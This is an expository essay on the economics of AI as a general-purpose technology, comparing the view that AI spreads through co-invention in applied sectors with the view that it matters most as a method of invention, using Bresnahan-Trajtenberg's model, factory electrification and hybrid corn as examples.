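# Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology: spread through applied fields or through invention in AI itself

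## What a general-purpose technology is

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving for decades, and that makes further invention worthwhile in those industries. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists use the idea to explain why long periods of growth seem to depend on a few technologies, and many now consider artificial intelligence a general-purpose technology. The abbreviation, GPT, also appears in the names of OpenAI's language models, where it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", so spelling the term out avoids confusion.

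Calling AI general-purpose leaves open how it changes the economy. AI may matter mainly through its own advance, with output rising as the models improve. Or it may matter mainly through what banks, hospitals and robot makers do with it, in which case better models contribute but most of the decisive work happens in those fields. *AI and the Economy* (2026), an overview of the economics of AI, leans towards the second view, on the ground that the greatest effects of general-purpose technologies often come from the secondary inventions they make possible. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan goes further, arguing that early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that AI will need some new innovations before it is general-purpose across many commercial sectors.

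Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, emphasize a different channel, the process of innovation. They expect AI to improve products and services directly, but they think its effect on innovation may be just as profound and may eventually outweigh the direct effect. These positions overlap more than they conflict. They are hard to distinguish partly because the phrase "AI changes the economy" combines a claim about who does the inventing with a claim about where the extra output comes from, and separating the two requires some theory.

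### The three criteria

The term's modern meaning comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995), which began as a working paper in 1992. The paper describes three properties of a general-purpose technology.

Pervasiveness is the "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors". The word "potential" matters, because it allows a young technology to qualify before it has spread. (Researchers who work with patents later built a generality index to put a number on this breadth.)

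Technological dynamism means that the technology itself keeps improving. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) explains why this belongs in the definition. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while firms adopt it, and the effect fades once everyone who wants it has it. If the core technology keeps improving, each improvement starts a new round of adoption and follow-on invention, so productivity growth stays higher for longer.

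The third property, innovational complementarity, does the most to distinguish general-purpose technologies from other widely used products. A better core technology raises the return on invention in the industries that use it, and more invention in those industries raises the return on improving the core. Many widely used products lack this property. Firms of every kind buy cardboard boxes, for example, but a slightly better box does not lead their engineers to invent anything. The electric motor did lead to further invention. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that besides lowering manufacturers' energy bills, it let factory owners rearrange production around it. They describe such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions".

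Nobody has set a threshold for any of the three conditions, such as how many industries must use a technology for it to be pervasive or how fast it must improve. This vagueness contributes to disputes over whether AI counts as a general-purpose technology in its own right. *AI and the Economy* says AI meets all three conditions, based on a list of fields that use it. That is a reasonable first impression, but the list is much weaker evidence than showing that better AI leads people in those fields to invent more.

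### The model

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turn the third criterion into a small model of incentives. A single producer of the core technology chooses the technology's quality, z, which includes speed, accuracy, reliability and anything else that users value. Several application sectors, such as banking and robotics, use the core technology and invent around it, and each chooses its own level of inventive effort, T. The two kinds of work do not substitute for each other. A chip maker, for example, cannot redesign a bank's lending process.

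Each sector's payoff rises with z and with T, as it would with any useful input. The model distinguishes a general-purpose technology by also assuming that one more unit of T brings a larger gain when z is higher. (In calculus, the cross-derivative of the payoff with respect to z and T is positive.) For example, a hospital has more reason to reorganise its emergency department around software that predicts heart attacks if the predictions are accurate. The assumption also implies that a hospital that has already reorganised will pay more for a further gain in accuracy than one that has not, so the core producer's reward for raising z grows with T.

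The core producer picks the z that suits it best given the current levels of T, and each sector picks the T that suits it best given the current z. The process settles at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody wants to change their choice. Because each side's best choice rises with the other's, the system amplifies any outside change. If improving the core becomes cheaper, z rises, the higher z leads the sectors to raise T, and the higher T makes a still higher z profitable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, regard this feedback loop between producing and using industries as the feature that separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones.

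### Why both sides invest too little

The equilibrium is flawed because of two externalities, which are effects on other people that the person causing them neither pays for nor gets paid for.

One runs vertically, between the core producer and its users. When the core producer raises z, it receives part of the gain through what users pay, and users keep the rest. The producer bears the whole cost but counts only its own share of the gain, so it stops improving z while further improvement would still be worth more to the producer and users together than it costs. Users likewise underinvest in T, because they bear the whole cost while some of the gain goes to the core producer through higher demand. Each shortfall also worsens the other, since a low z gives users less reason to raise T and a low T gives the producer less reason to raise z.

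The other externality is horizontal, between application sectors that may never deal with one another. When one sector increases its effort, or a new sector begins to use the technology, the market for quality grows. This makes it worthwhile for the core producer to raise z, which gives every other sector a better core technology. For example, demand from video games paid for years of improvement in graphics chips, which AI researchers later used for their own work without compensating the gamers.

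Cockburn and colleagues add that the damage affects where investment goes as well as how much there is. Sectors that can keep more of the return on their inventions will invest more, so private returns can steer investment away from the sectors where it is most valuable to society.

### A simplified illustration

A few invented numbers illustrate how large these effects can be. The example is much cruder than the 1995 model, and its only merit is simplicity. It has two application sectors, one core producer and no prices.

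Each sector puts in effort T, gets a value of (1+T)z from a technology of quality z, and splits that value equally with the core producer. The effort costs the sector T²/2, and the quality costs the core producer 2z².

When the parties act separately, each sector keeps ½(1+T)z. One more unit of effort brings it z/2 and costs it T, so it stops at T = z/2. The core producer collects ½(1+T)z from each of the two sectors, for a total of (1+T)z. One more unit of quality brings in 1+T and costs 4z, so the producer stops at z = (1+T)/4. Substituting T = z/2 gives z = (1+z/2)/4, so z = 2/7, or about 0.29, and T = 1/7, or about 0.14. The two sectors together create a value of 32/49 at a total cost of 9/49, leaving a surplus of 23/49, or about 0.47.

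A joint planner counts the whole gain from each step. One more unit of effort in a sector now adds z, so T = z. One more unit of quality adds 2(1+T) and still costs 4z, so z = (1+T)/2. Both conditions hold at z = 1 and T = 1. Value is then 4 and costs are 3, which leaves a surplus of 1, more than twice what the parties get on their own.

| Case | Quality z | Effort T | Net gain of each sector | Net gain of core producer | Total surplus |
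|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sectors, acting separately | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Two sectors, planning jointly, equal split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Three sectors, acting separately | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 1.20 |

The middle row shows why goodwill is not enough to reach the better outcome. Under an equal split, the core producer would take in 2 and spend 2, leaving it worse off than when it acted in its own interest. It would agree only if the sectors paid it extra, and they would have to settle that payment before either side had invented anything. Changing the split does not solve the problem either, because no division can give both sides the full gain at once. A larger share for the core producer raises z but weakens the sectors' incentive to exert themselves. With these numbers, the best division gives the core producer roughly three-quarters of the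 value, and even then the surplus reaches only about 0.56.

The horizontal externality appears when a third sector enters. The core producer now collects from three sectors, so its rule becomes z = 3(1+T)/8, and the separate outcome rises to z of about 0.46 and T of about 0.23. The net gain of each original sector rises from 0.15 to 0.26, although neither deals with the newcomer. Entry adds about 0.73 to total surplus, but the newcomer keeps only 0.26 of that. If entry cost it 0.4, it would stay out, even though its entry would still raise total surplus.

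The magnitudes apply only to this example. With four sectors the formulas stop working, because the joint surplus grows without limit. The direction of the effects carries over to the real case because it follows from the complementarity and the split, regardless of the numbers.

The illustration also assumes that the parties know about each other, but often they do not. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, uses the term "entrepreneurial knowledge" for what people in one firm or industry know about the needs and possibilities of another. Someone who could invent a core technology may not know what users would build on it, and users cannot plan around a technology that does not exist.

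Made-up figures can illustrate Bresnahan's model. Invention A costs 10 and is worth only 8 by itself. Combined with a complementary invention B, it would yield an extra 12, of which A's inventor would get half. An inventor who was sure of B would expect a return of 8 − 10 + 6 = 4 and go ahead. One who saw only a 20 per cent chance of finding a suitable B would expect 8 − 10 + 1.2 = −0.8 and would not. Suppose somebody then puts B on the market for unrelated reasons. The potential inventor of A can now examine B, which raises the chance of a match to perhaps 60 per cent. The expected return becomes 8 − 10 + 3.6 = 1.6, so the inventor would go ahead.

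So an early product can matter more than its quality would suggest, because it lets each side see what the other could do. Bresnahan argues that in the automation of office work, inventors seldom set out to build a general-purpose technology for uses they had foreseen, because hardly anyone had such foresight.

### Co-invention

In the model, the single letter T stands for everything users do. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) calls this work co-invention, to distinguish it from the original invention of the technology. Co-invention is the inventive work users do to turn a general capability into a working application. It includes redesigning jobs, retraining people and changing who decides what, as well as writing software. Bresnahan and Greenstein describe it as potentially complex and uncertain, and as a possible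 bottleneck in technical progress.

Their evidence comes from an earlier shift in computing, from mainframes to client/server systems. In the 1980s large organisations ran payrolls, reservations and cash machine networks on central mainframes, which were powerful but hard to use and hard to change. Client/server computing was meant to split the work between easy-to-use desktop machines and powerful servers on a network. Prototypes existed by the late 1980s, technologists forecast a fairly quick transition, and mainframe makers soon saw their sales and market value fall sharply. Corporate data centres changed more slowly, and mainframe capacity kept growing early in the switch, though at a lower rate.

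Bresnahan and Greenstein used surveys covering more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States to ask why. They tested and rejected the explanations then popular in the industry, among them lock-in to a single vendor and obstruction by computing departments. Co-invention costs fitted the same data better, although the surveys did not measure those costs directly and the argument relies on proxies. Organisations with complex or idiosyncratic applications faced the highest costs, and commercial software tools did little to lower them.

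Agrawal and colleagues argue that adoption of a technology depends on how valuable its particular function is to users, as well as on the cost of co-invention. They cite a study by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Establishments in big cities, where technical expertise is easier to find, were more likely to adopt demanding internet systems for managing resources and customers. Establishments in less populated places, where cheap communication with distant firms is worth more, were more likely to adopt email and web browsing, which need little expertise. Agrawal and colleagues take AI's function to be prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information.

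The same paper has an example of co-invention that involves almost no engineering. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had used the records of 246,265 emergency visits to build a system that estimated the risk of a heart attack substantially better than doctors did. Agrawal and colleagues ask what a hospital would have to change to benefit from it. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test, at about $4,000, or send the patient straight to catheterisation, a more invasive and definitive procedure at about $28,000. With rough figures for costs and benefits, doctors and administrators would both start with the stress test when the predicted risk is 15 per cent and go straight to catheterisation when it is 99 per cent. At 50 per cent, the doctors would still start with the stress test, but the administrators would skip it.

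A better prediction can thus move patients from the range where the decision-makers agree into one where they disagree. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a hospital might need new billing procedures or different liability protection to resolve the disagreement, and that administrators who foresee it might decline the software. Their payoffs are illustrative, not estimates. The case qualifies the 1995 model, in which a higher z always makes T more rewarding, because a higher z can also make T harder to carry out in a hospital with several decision-makers.

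### Embedding, stand-alone invention and methods of invention

Three further terms describe AI inventions and their uses.

Embedding means building AI into the products, machines or processes of an application sector. A maker of industrial robots embeds AI when it adds learned vision to its arms, as does a bank when it adds fraud detection to its payment system. Embedding often goes together with co-invention, the inventive work of getting the AI into place, but the two are distinct. Agrawal and colleagues observe that financial firms put AI into fraud detection and left the surrounding workflow much as it was, so this embedding involved rather little co-invention. Google, Facebook and Amazon, by contrast, had the data and the flexibility to rework whole processes around prediction. Bresnahan thinks this is why the information technology companies were the first to see a substantial gain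 in productivity.

Stand-alone invention is invention in AI itself, such as a new model design or learning method, counted apart from any product that uses it. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) makes this distinction in patent data for 1980 to 2019, separating core AI, traditional robots, and robots with AI functions. It concludes that AI's impact as a general-purpose technology depends both on its growth as an inventive field and on the institutions and sectors in which it becomes embodied.

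The core technology is not always easy to separate from its applications. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as a knock-on innovation because it was a conversational interface to models that OpenAI already had, which earlier users had to reach through Python programs or a developers' website. This puts one of the best-known inventions in AI among the applications. A count by company would put it with the core technology, because that was OpenAI's main business.

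A method of invention is a technology that makes research and development more productive. The phrase goes back to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 described double-cross hybridisation of corn as "the invention of a method of inventing". Hybridisation gave breeders a procedure for producing many new varieties, each suited to its own locality, rather than a single new variety. Cockburn and colleagues also cite optical lenses, which were a useful product as spectacles but also opened whole fields of inquiry when microscopes and telescopes let people see things that had been too small or too far away.

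A technology can be general-purpose, a method of invention, or both. The OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse, changed how biomedical researchers work but has no evident use in energy or aerospace. Many research tools do less than that and only make an existing procedure cheaper. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), an earlier paper by Baily and colleagues, uses the electric dynamo as its example of a general-purpose technology and the compound microscope as its example of a method of invention. Digital computing was both, and Cockburn and colleagues suspect that machine learning is too. They add that economists poorly understand technologies that are both.

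In the illustration, a method of invention lowers the cost of T, of z, or of both. Suppose a research tool halves the cost of effort in the application sectors, from T²/2 to T²/4, and changes nothing else. With two sectors acting separately, z rises from 0.29 to 0.33, T from 0.14 to 0.33, and total surplus from 0.47 to 0.61. The core producer improves its technology because its customers are inventing more, even though its own costs have not changed. A method of invention therefore works through the feedback loop between core and applications.

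### Where AI inventions are made and how AI raises output

These terms make it possible to separate two questions that writers on AI often merge. The first is where AI inventions are made. Their inventors may work in AI laboratories or in firms that build robots, drugs or payment systems. The second is how AI raises output. It may do an existing task at lower cost, make a new product or a reorganised process possible, or speed up the research that leads to later products.

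The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. A laboratory may devise a new method for recognising images, which is stand-alone invention, but the method may add nothing to output until robot makers build it into machines that factories buy. Conversely, Atomwise, a start-up that Cockburn and colleagues describe, trained neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. The firm was in an application sector, but its invention was a research tool, so any gain in output would come through new medicines. At the time of their chapter, no drug found by such methods had reached the market.

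A surge in core AI patents shows that inventors are busy in AI itself, but not that AI raises output without work in the application sectors. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the quality of the core technology (z) can be high while the level of technology in the application sectors (T) is low, which is a disappointing outcome. Patents on AI-equipped robots also don't show that AI models are a minor ingredient, since better models may be the reason those patents were worth pursuing.

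Even complete data on both questions would not let us divide the credit cleanly. In the illustration's joint plan, with z and T both at 1, the two sectors create a value of 4. Without any application effort the value would be 2, a loss of 2. Without the core technology it would be zero, a loss of 4. The two losses add up to 6, more than the total value of 4, because each contribution is worth more when the other is present. Anyone who credits the models or the applications with a percentage of AI's economic effect therefore has to say what they are holding fixed.

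## The case that AI spreads by being built into other industries

On this view, AI raises output when people in other industries redesign their products and their work around it, and the pace of that redesign limits the pace of growth. Bresnahan has argued this, starting from the firms that first made money from AI.

### Deep and narrow

Bresnahan's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) describes two kinds of AI in large-scale commercial use. Matching engines choose which product, advertisement or post to show to each person. User interfaces let people talk or type to a machine in ordinary language. These technologies already supported hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but Bresnahan finds no case in which they took over a task from a worker. Amazon, for example, had never employed people to choose products for each visitor to its site. The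 firms were putting more capital into work that machines already did.

Bresnahan thinks that when machines replace people, they do so because one whole system of production replaces another. An online shop, for example, takes business from a high-street shop and needs less labour for each sale, but its customers may come for the range and convenience as much as for the price. If Bresnahan is right, the lists of tasks AI could perform that many forecasts start from are a poor guide to its effects.

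Amazon, Google and Facebook could apply AI easily because they had, in effect, already done the co-invention by building up data and flexible processes. In his 2024 paper, Bresnahan argues more generally that the early uses of AI succeeded where they did not require digital transformation, which roughly means moving a firm's records and procedures into software. Every path he sees to wider use does require it.

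Mistakes also did these firms little harm. At a 2024 panel, transcribed as the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Bresnahan pointed out that modern AI is statistical and will sometimes be wrong. If Amazon shows a customer four products and none appeals, the customer looks for something else. A hospital cannot treat a missed heart attack so lightly. Outside targeted advertising and low-price retail, Bresnahan said, somebody has to invent a way to limit the harm from mistakes. The economist Carol Corrado gave an example at the same panel. Companies load their product manuals into a language model, let it answer customers' questions, and train it to hand over to a human expert when it cannot find an answer.

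The 1995 model suggests another advantage for companies such as Google and Amazon, which both develop and apply AI. The vertical externality disappears within these companies, but a hospital that buys its software from a supplier still faces it.

Bresnahan described American use of AI in August 2024 as "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He said a couple of dozen companies had stunning applications, and about 6 per cent had one that management had heard of. Early use of language models was similar. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Shane Greenstein on Co-Invention and the Geography of AI Innovation* (2024), the Harvard economist Shane Greenstein recalls that Google first put them into its existing businesses, apparently beginning with translation and then moving to advertising auctions. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, find that early uses of AI mostly affected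 sectors that were already digital. They suspect that incentive problems and adjustment costs hold back sectors such as agriculture and construction more than technical limits do. They also write that inventors in those sectors may have less reason to build on the leading models if a few firms control them.

High profits at a few firms are weaker evidence about growth than they may seem. Bresnahan said that predicting which advertisement a person will click on was the most valuable problem for firms to solve first, but not the one he would have chosen for the economy. Advertisers gain partly by taking sales from other sellers. Successful AI applications are also harder to copy than earlier software. Corrado observed that a competitor can copy the technology almost for free but has to collect the data behind the application again.

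This narrowness may not be permanent. Bresnahan thinks growth would boom if uses as good as the early ones spread throughout the economy. He compared generative AI to the graphical interface, which in the 1990s let ordinary employees use systems that had needed specialists. Suppliers of business software are building generative AI into their products, which could bring it to firms with few experts of their own. Firms outside information technology are also producing AI innovations. According to *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms*, AI's share of all innovations in those industries rose from 7 per cent in 2001 to 23 per cent in 2023.

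### From one large motor to many small ones

The standard historical example for this view is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and the first power stations opened soon afterwards, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. That share took roughly two more decades to pass half, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came only in the early 1920s.

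In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine. According to a retelling of David's argument on the History News Network, this arrangement determined the building's layout. Owners stacked several floors around the engine, and the drive belts all ran at the same speed. Machines stood where the shaft could reach them, even if that meant hauling half-finished goods back and forth.

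Factory owners first used electricity in the obvious way, by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor. They kept the same shafts, belts and building, and goods took the same route through the factory. The owners might save some fuel, but little else changed. Larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, known as unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work required, on a single floor if that suited, and run one without turning a shaft for all the others.

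*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but that the increase in output from each unit of capital and labour was more important. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) connects the acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War to a new kind of factory designed around electric power. These factories saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker across a wide range of industries.

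Many factory owners had good reasons to wait. A sound building with a working steam engine still earned money, and tearing it down for a layout that few engineers had mastered was risky. The delay is therefore not evidence that the motor was a poor invention.

The telephone industry had a similar experience for different reasons. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, draws on research by Feigenbaum and Gross into why AT&T was slow to automate its switchboards. Operators did more than connect calls, and nearly every other part of the business depended on how they worked, so replacing them meant changing those parts too.

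These cases show that the complements to a useful technology can take decades to develop, but they do not show how long AI's will take, because conditions differ. The boom of the 1920s, for instance, helped American manufacturers build new plants, and software is easier to replace than a brick factory.

### Point solutions and system-wide change

In a 2023 conversation published in UX Magazine's *Cheap Prediction, Expensive Change* (2026), Avi Goldfarb calls the AI equivalent of the single large motor a point solution. With a point solution, a firm adds AI to an existing workflow and does the same work slightly better, while a system solution changes the workflow itself. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) uses a small model to work out when a point solution is enough.

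In the model, a firm makes two decisions. A retailer, for example, decides what to recommend to a customer and what to keep in stock. A recommendation that suits the customer is worth α, and stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ. In some firms these two gains are independent. In others the firm earns nothing unless it gets both decisions right, and then it earns β, which is more than α and γ combined. A number m measures how modular the firm is, from 0 in this second case to 1 when the gains are fully independent.

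Amazon's store is near the modular end, because a customer may buy a second-best product that is in stock and easy to order. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and mails them to its customers, is near the other end. It gains nothing from stocking and shipping a shirt that the customer sends back.

Without AI, the person making recommendations always suggests the most popular product, which is right with probability ρ, so the person in charge of stock always has that product ready. The firm's expected return is m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ.

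Now suppose an AI predicts perfectly what each customer wants, and its recommendations vary from one customer to the next. The stock manager cannot see the recommendation and does best to keep preparing for the popular product, which matches it only with probability ρ. The return becomes m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ, a change of m(1 − ρ)(α − γ). Even perfect prediction therefore raises the return only if α is larger than γ, and it has no effect when m = 0.

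Third, the firm can set up a way to tell the stock manager whenever the prediction departs from the usual choice, at a cost of c per message. Both decisions can then be right every time, and the return is m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c. The invented values α = 3, γ = 2, β = 6, ρ = 0.4 and c = 1 illustrate how much this matters.

| Firm | No AI | AI with no other change | AI with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
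| Modular (m = 1) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Interdependent (m = 0) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

A point solution gives the modular firm a modest gain and the interdependent firm nothing. Once the two decision-makers can coordinate, the interdependent firm gains 3.0 and overtakes the modular one, which gains 1.2.

Bresnahan expected AI to spread mainly among firms that were already modular, with others having to become modular first. Agrawal and colleagues agree if nothing else about the firm changes, but they find that when firms can reorganise, the largest gains are in those where adoption looked least promising. Their result leaves out most of the cost of reorganising, because it counts only the cost of messages. It also assumes that both decision-makers want the same thing, which was not true of the doctors and administrators in their hospital example.

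In their paper on general-purpose technologies, Agrawal and colleagues cite American hospitals as an example of how much the cost of co-invention matters. Costs fell after several years at hospitals that adopted electronic medical records in cities with many health IT workers. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

The firms with the most to gain from cheaper prediction are those whose decisions suffer most from missing information. The total effect also depends on how much more prediction people want when its price falls. Thomas Watson of IBM is supposed to have estimated world demand for computers at five. That estimate makes sense only if people don't find new uses for arithmetic when it becomes cheap.

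AI prediction is valuable because it lets a firm treat different cases differently, but that variation also makes it harder for the rest of the firm to keep up.

### Which co-inventions create the value

If most of the value comes from co-invention, it matters whether it comes from many small adaptations or a few large ones. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025) examines this for the web and the smartphone, and distinguishes two kinds of project. In incremental co-invention, a firm uses the technology to extend what it already does, as when a newspaper puts its articles online. The cost is low, and the gain is small but fairly predictable. In novel co-invention, a firm introduces a new product or service at high cost, with a small chance of a very large return. Netflix, for example, needed more than seven years to find a reliable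 way to stream films on a large scale.

An incremental project adds a few per cent to an existing business, so similar firms should gain in proportion to their size. Greenstein describes a test of this prediction in Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025). The economists compared the audiences of more than 2,000 American radio stations in 1993 with their online audiences in 2013, and did the same for the circulation of about 100 newspapers. Radio stations with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences in 2013, as predicted, and there was no sign of a successful novel project among them. Large newspapers did somewhat better online than their size alone would imply.

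To compare the total value of the two kinds of co-invention, the economists collected data on 2,400 leading online properties in 2013, split about equally between websites and smartphone apps, and classified each by the kind of co-invention behind it. Incremental projects accounted for about 6 per cent of the value they observed. Many small firms were missing from the data, so the economists also calculated an upper limit by crediting all the missing value to incremental projects, which still gave a share below 18 per cent. Novel co-invention therefore created between four and a half and sixteen times as much private value as the incremental kind.

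No theory required this result, since enough small gains could have outweighed a few big ones. It probably arose because the size of the existing business limits an incremental gain. A 3 per cent improvement to a local radio station is worth 3 per cent of a local radio station. A new service has no such limit, and one success on the scale of Google's search advertising can outweigh a great many failures and small improvements.

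As the embedding view holds, the value came from what firms built on the web and the smartphone. But few industries produced it, which complicates the view. Four media and entertainment industries and retail accounted for 97 per cent of the value from novel projects, and targeted advertising contributed the most. Health care and most of manufacturing were absent. The successful novel projects were also concentrated around San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Los Angeles, while incremental ones were spread as widely as the businesses that undertook them. If AI follows the same course, most firms could adopt it and still see only small returns.

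The sample limits how far this result generalizes. Data on websites and apps would miss many improvements inside a factory or a hospital, so the absence of those industries may partly reflect the choice of data. A list of leading properties also omits most failures, along with the money firms lost on novel projects. The study measures what companies earned, so it leaves out the value customers got from free services.

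### Spread and national advantage

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies affect growth late and through many industries, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely. For these technologies, he rejects the common account that a country becomes an economic leader by inventing them and dominating the industries that make them. To spread them, a country needs above all a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology, along with the schools and technical standards that support them.

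Ding's evidence comes mainly from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-based manufacturing through many American industries, helped by a broad system of training in mechanical engineering. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers across the American economy.

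An industry's share of GDP can also understate how much the economy gains from what it produces. The economist Diane Coyle notes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that electricity generation makes up only about 2 per cent of British GDP, although nearly everything else depends on it. She expects AI's share to shrink in the same way as it becomes cheap. A low share means that most of the benefit has gone to users.

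A handful of historical cases cannot rule out other explanations for American success, such as the size of the American market. Ding's argument also depends on inventions crossing borders, as when British and German inventions reached American firms. If a government or company could keep the best AI models or chips from other countries, leadership in invention would matter more than it did in his cases.

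### Whether AI can do the adapting itself

These arguments all rely on earlier technologies, which could do little to help with their own adoption. A dynamo, for example, could not redesign a factory's layout. AI can write the software that connects a model to a firm's records, turn old files into usable data and propose a new procedure. In the terms of the 1995 model, better core technology would make application work easier as well as more rewarding. Adoption could then speed up as the models improved, without waiting for more specialists.

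The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) observes that businesses already have many of the data, computing and cloud systems that AI needs, and that to many users generative AI is just another app. Buyers also appear more willing to adopt AI. Michael Rosenbaum, whose company Arena Analytics sells AI predictions to employers, told the 2024 panel that customers took eight months to sign a contract in 2022, but an average of 64 days from late 2023.

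AI adoption could speed up suddenly even if it has been slow so far. Demirer, Horton and colleagues model a job as a series of steps and find evidence that people hand AI several adjacent steps at a time. Suppose AI can do steps one, two, four and five of a job but not step three. A person has to take over in the middle, which makes using AI less attractive. A small improvement that lets AI do step three can make it worthwhile to hand over all five. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect small gains in AI quality to trigger abrupt reorganisations of work. But they also find that people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered, which supports the other side of the argument because it means that adoption still depends on how a firm has arranged its work.

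The timing of AI's arrival does not settle whether it spreads through applied fields or through invention in AI itself. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares how long AI and earlier technologies took to go from the first usable product to the first mass standard. The personal computer took four years, from the machines of 1977 to the IBM PC, and AI took 3.7, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The paper calls the spread of AI at work "fast but not without precedent". But the comparison depends on treating GPT-2 as a usable product, which is debatable, and it ends at the first mass standard, when redesign would begin.

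The best reply to the objection is that much of the adapting is not technical work. Corrado described a Siemens factory where a system advised workers when to turn a dial. Before letting the system turn the dial itself, the company spent years comparing its advice with what the workers did. Bresnahan called moving judgement from people to machines an organisational problem and expected it to take decades across the economy. An AI can draft new liability terms for a hospital in minutes, but the doctors, administrators and insurers still have to accept them. It also cannot recover records that a firm never kept.

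The objection is strongest where the missing piece is software and weakest where people must give up authority or accept a new risk. Neither side has shown how much of the total cost of co-invention comes from each. The balance may also shift as more reliable models weaken Bresnahan's point about costly mistakes and new firms organise themselves around AI from the start, much as new factories could adopt unit drive without tearing anything down.

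The most useful evidence would come from following similar projects through several generations of models, from the decision to adopt AI to a working new process. If AI can do the adapting, total time and cost should fall sharply, especially in firms with few specialists, and the lead of highly digital firms should shrink. If organisation is the bottleneck, programming will get faster but the whole project will take nearly as long. A sharper test would compare two uses of the same model in one industry, one that needs only new software and one that changes who makes a decision. Counts of adopters cannot distinguish these cases, because a firm that gives its staff a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business.

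## The case that AI matters most as a way of inventing

Some economists expect AI to matter most as a research tool. A tool that speeds up research can raise output repeatedly, because later products arrive sooner, whereas a machine that makes a product more cheaply raises output once. These economists accept that hospitals and factories will still have to adapt new inventions to their own use, but they think the larger effect will come from faster invention in every field, including AI itself.

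### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is the original example of a method of invention. To make it, a breeder fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for at least four years, keeping only the best descendants. These inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some crosses yield more than ordinary corn. The geneticist George Shull suggested this method in 1908. Selling the seed was harder, because it grew on one of the weak parents, which produced few kernels, often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, of an experiment station in Connecticut, proposed the double cross, in which the breeder crosses two hybrids so that the seed for sale grows on a strong plant.

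Iowa farmers sowed 6 per cent of their corn land with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940. Parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10 per cent until after 1948. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) attributes such gaps partly to the fact that for years nobody had bred a good hybrid for the South. Breeders had to apply the method of hybrid breeding again in each area because growing seasons, insects and diseases differed.

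Seed companies went first to the places where they expected the highest profits. Griliches (1960) showed this in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* by comparing dates of entry with the density of corn growing. Public research changed the order somewhat, because the experiment stations of Minnesota and Wisconsin began work early and helped hybrids spread north faster than south. Even after good seed was on sale, farmers tried it on a small part of their land before they trusted it with the rest.

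The double cross made local invention far more productive, but local invention was still necessary, and the South got its hybrids about a decade after the Corn Belt.

### Deep learning as a research tool

Cockburn and colleagues think that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, could do for many fields what the double cross did for corn breeding. Much research is a search through candidates, most of which fail, and each trial takes a skilled person's time. A network that predicts which candidates will work reduces the time each trial takes. Laboratories would then spend less on skilled labour and more on data and computing. Researchers could also work on problems that had seemed hopeless because nobody had a theory of them.

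Prediction without a theory can leave the significance of a discovery unnoticed. Cockburn and colleagues imagine a neural network that finds the double helix in X-ray images of DNA, quickly and at almost no expense. Someone with broad knowledge of biology would probably still have to notice that the two matching strands suggest how living things copy their genes.

They sort technologies by whether they are general-purpose and whether they are methods of invention.

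| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving cars |
| Method of invention | Fixed algorithms, such as those for reading brain scans | Deep learning |

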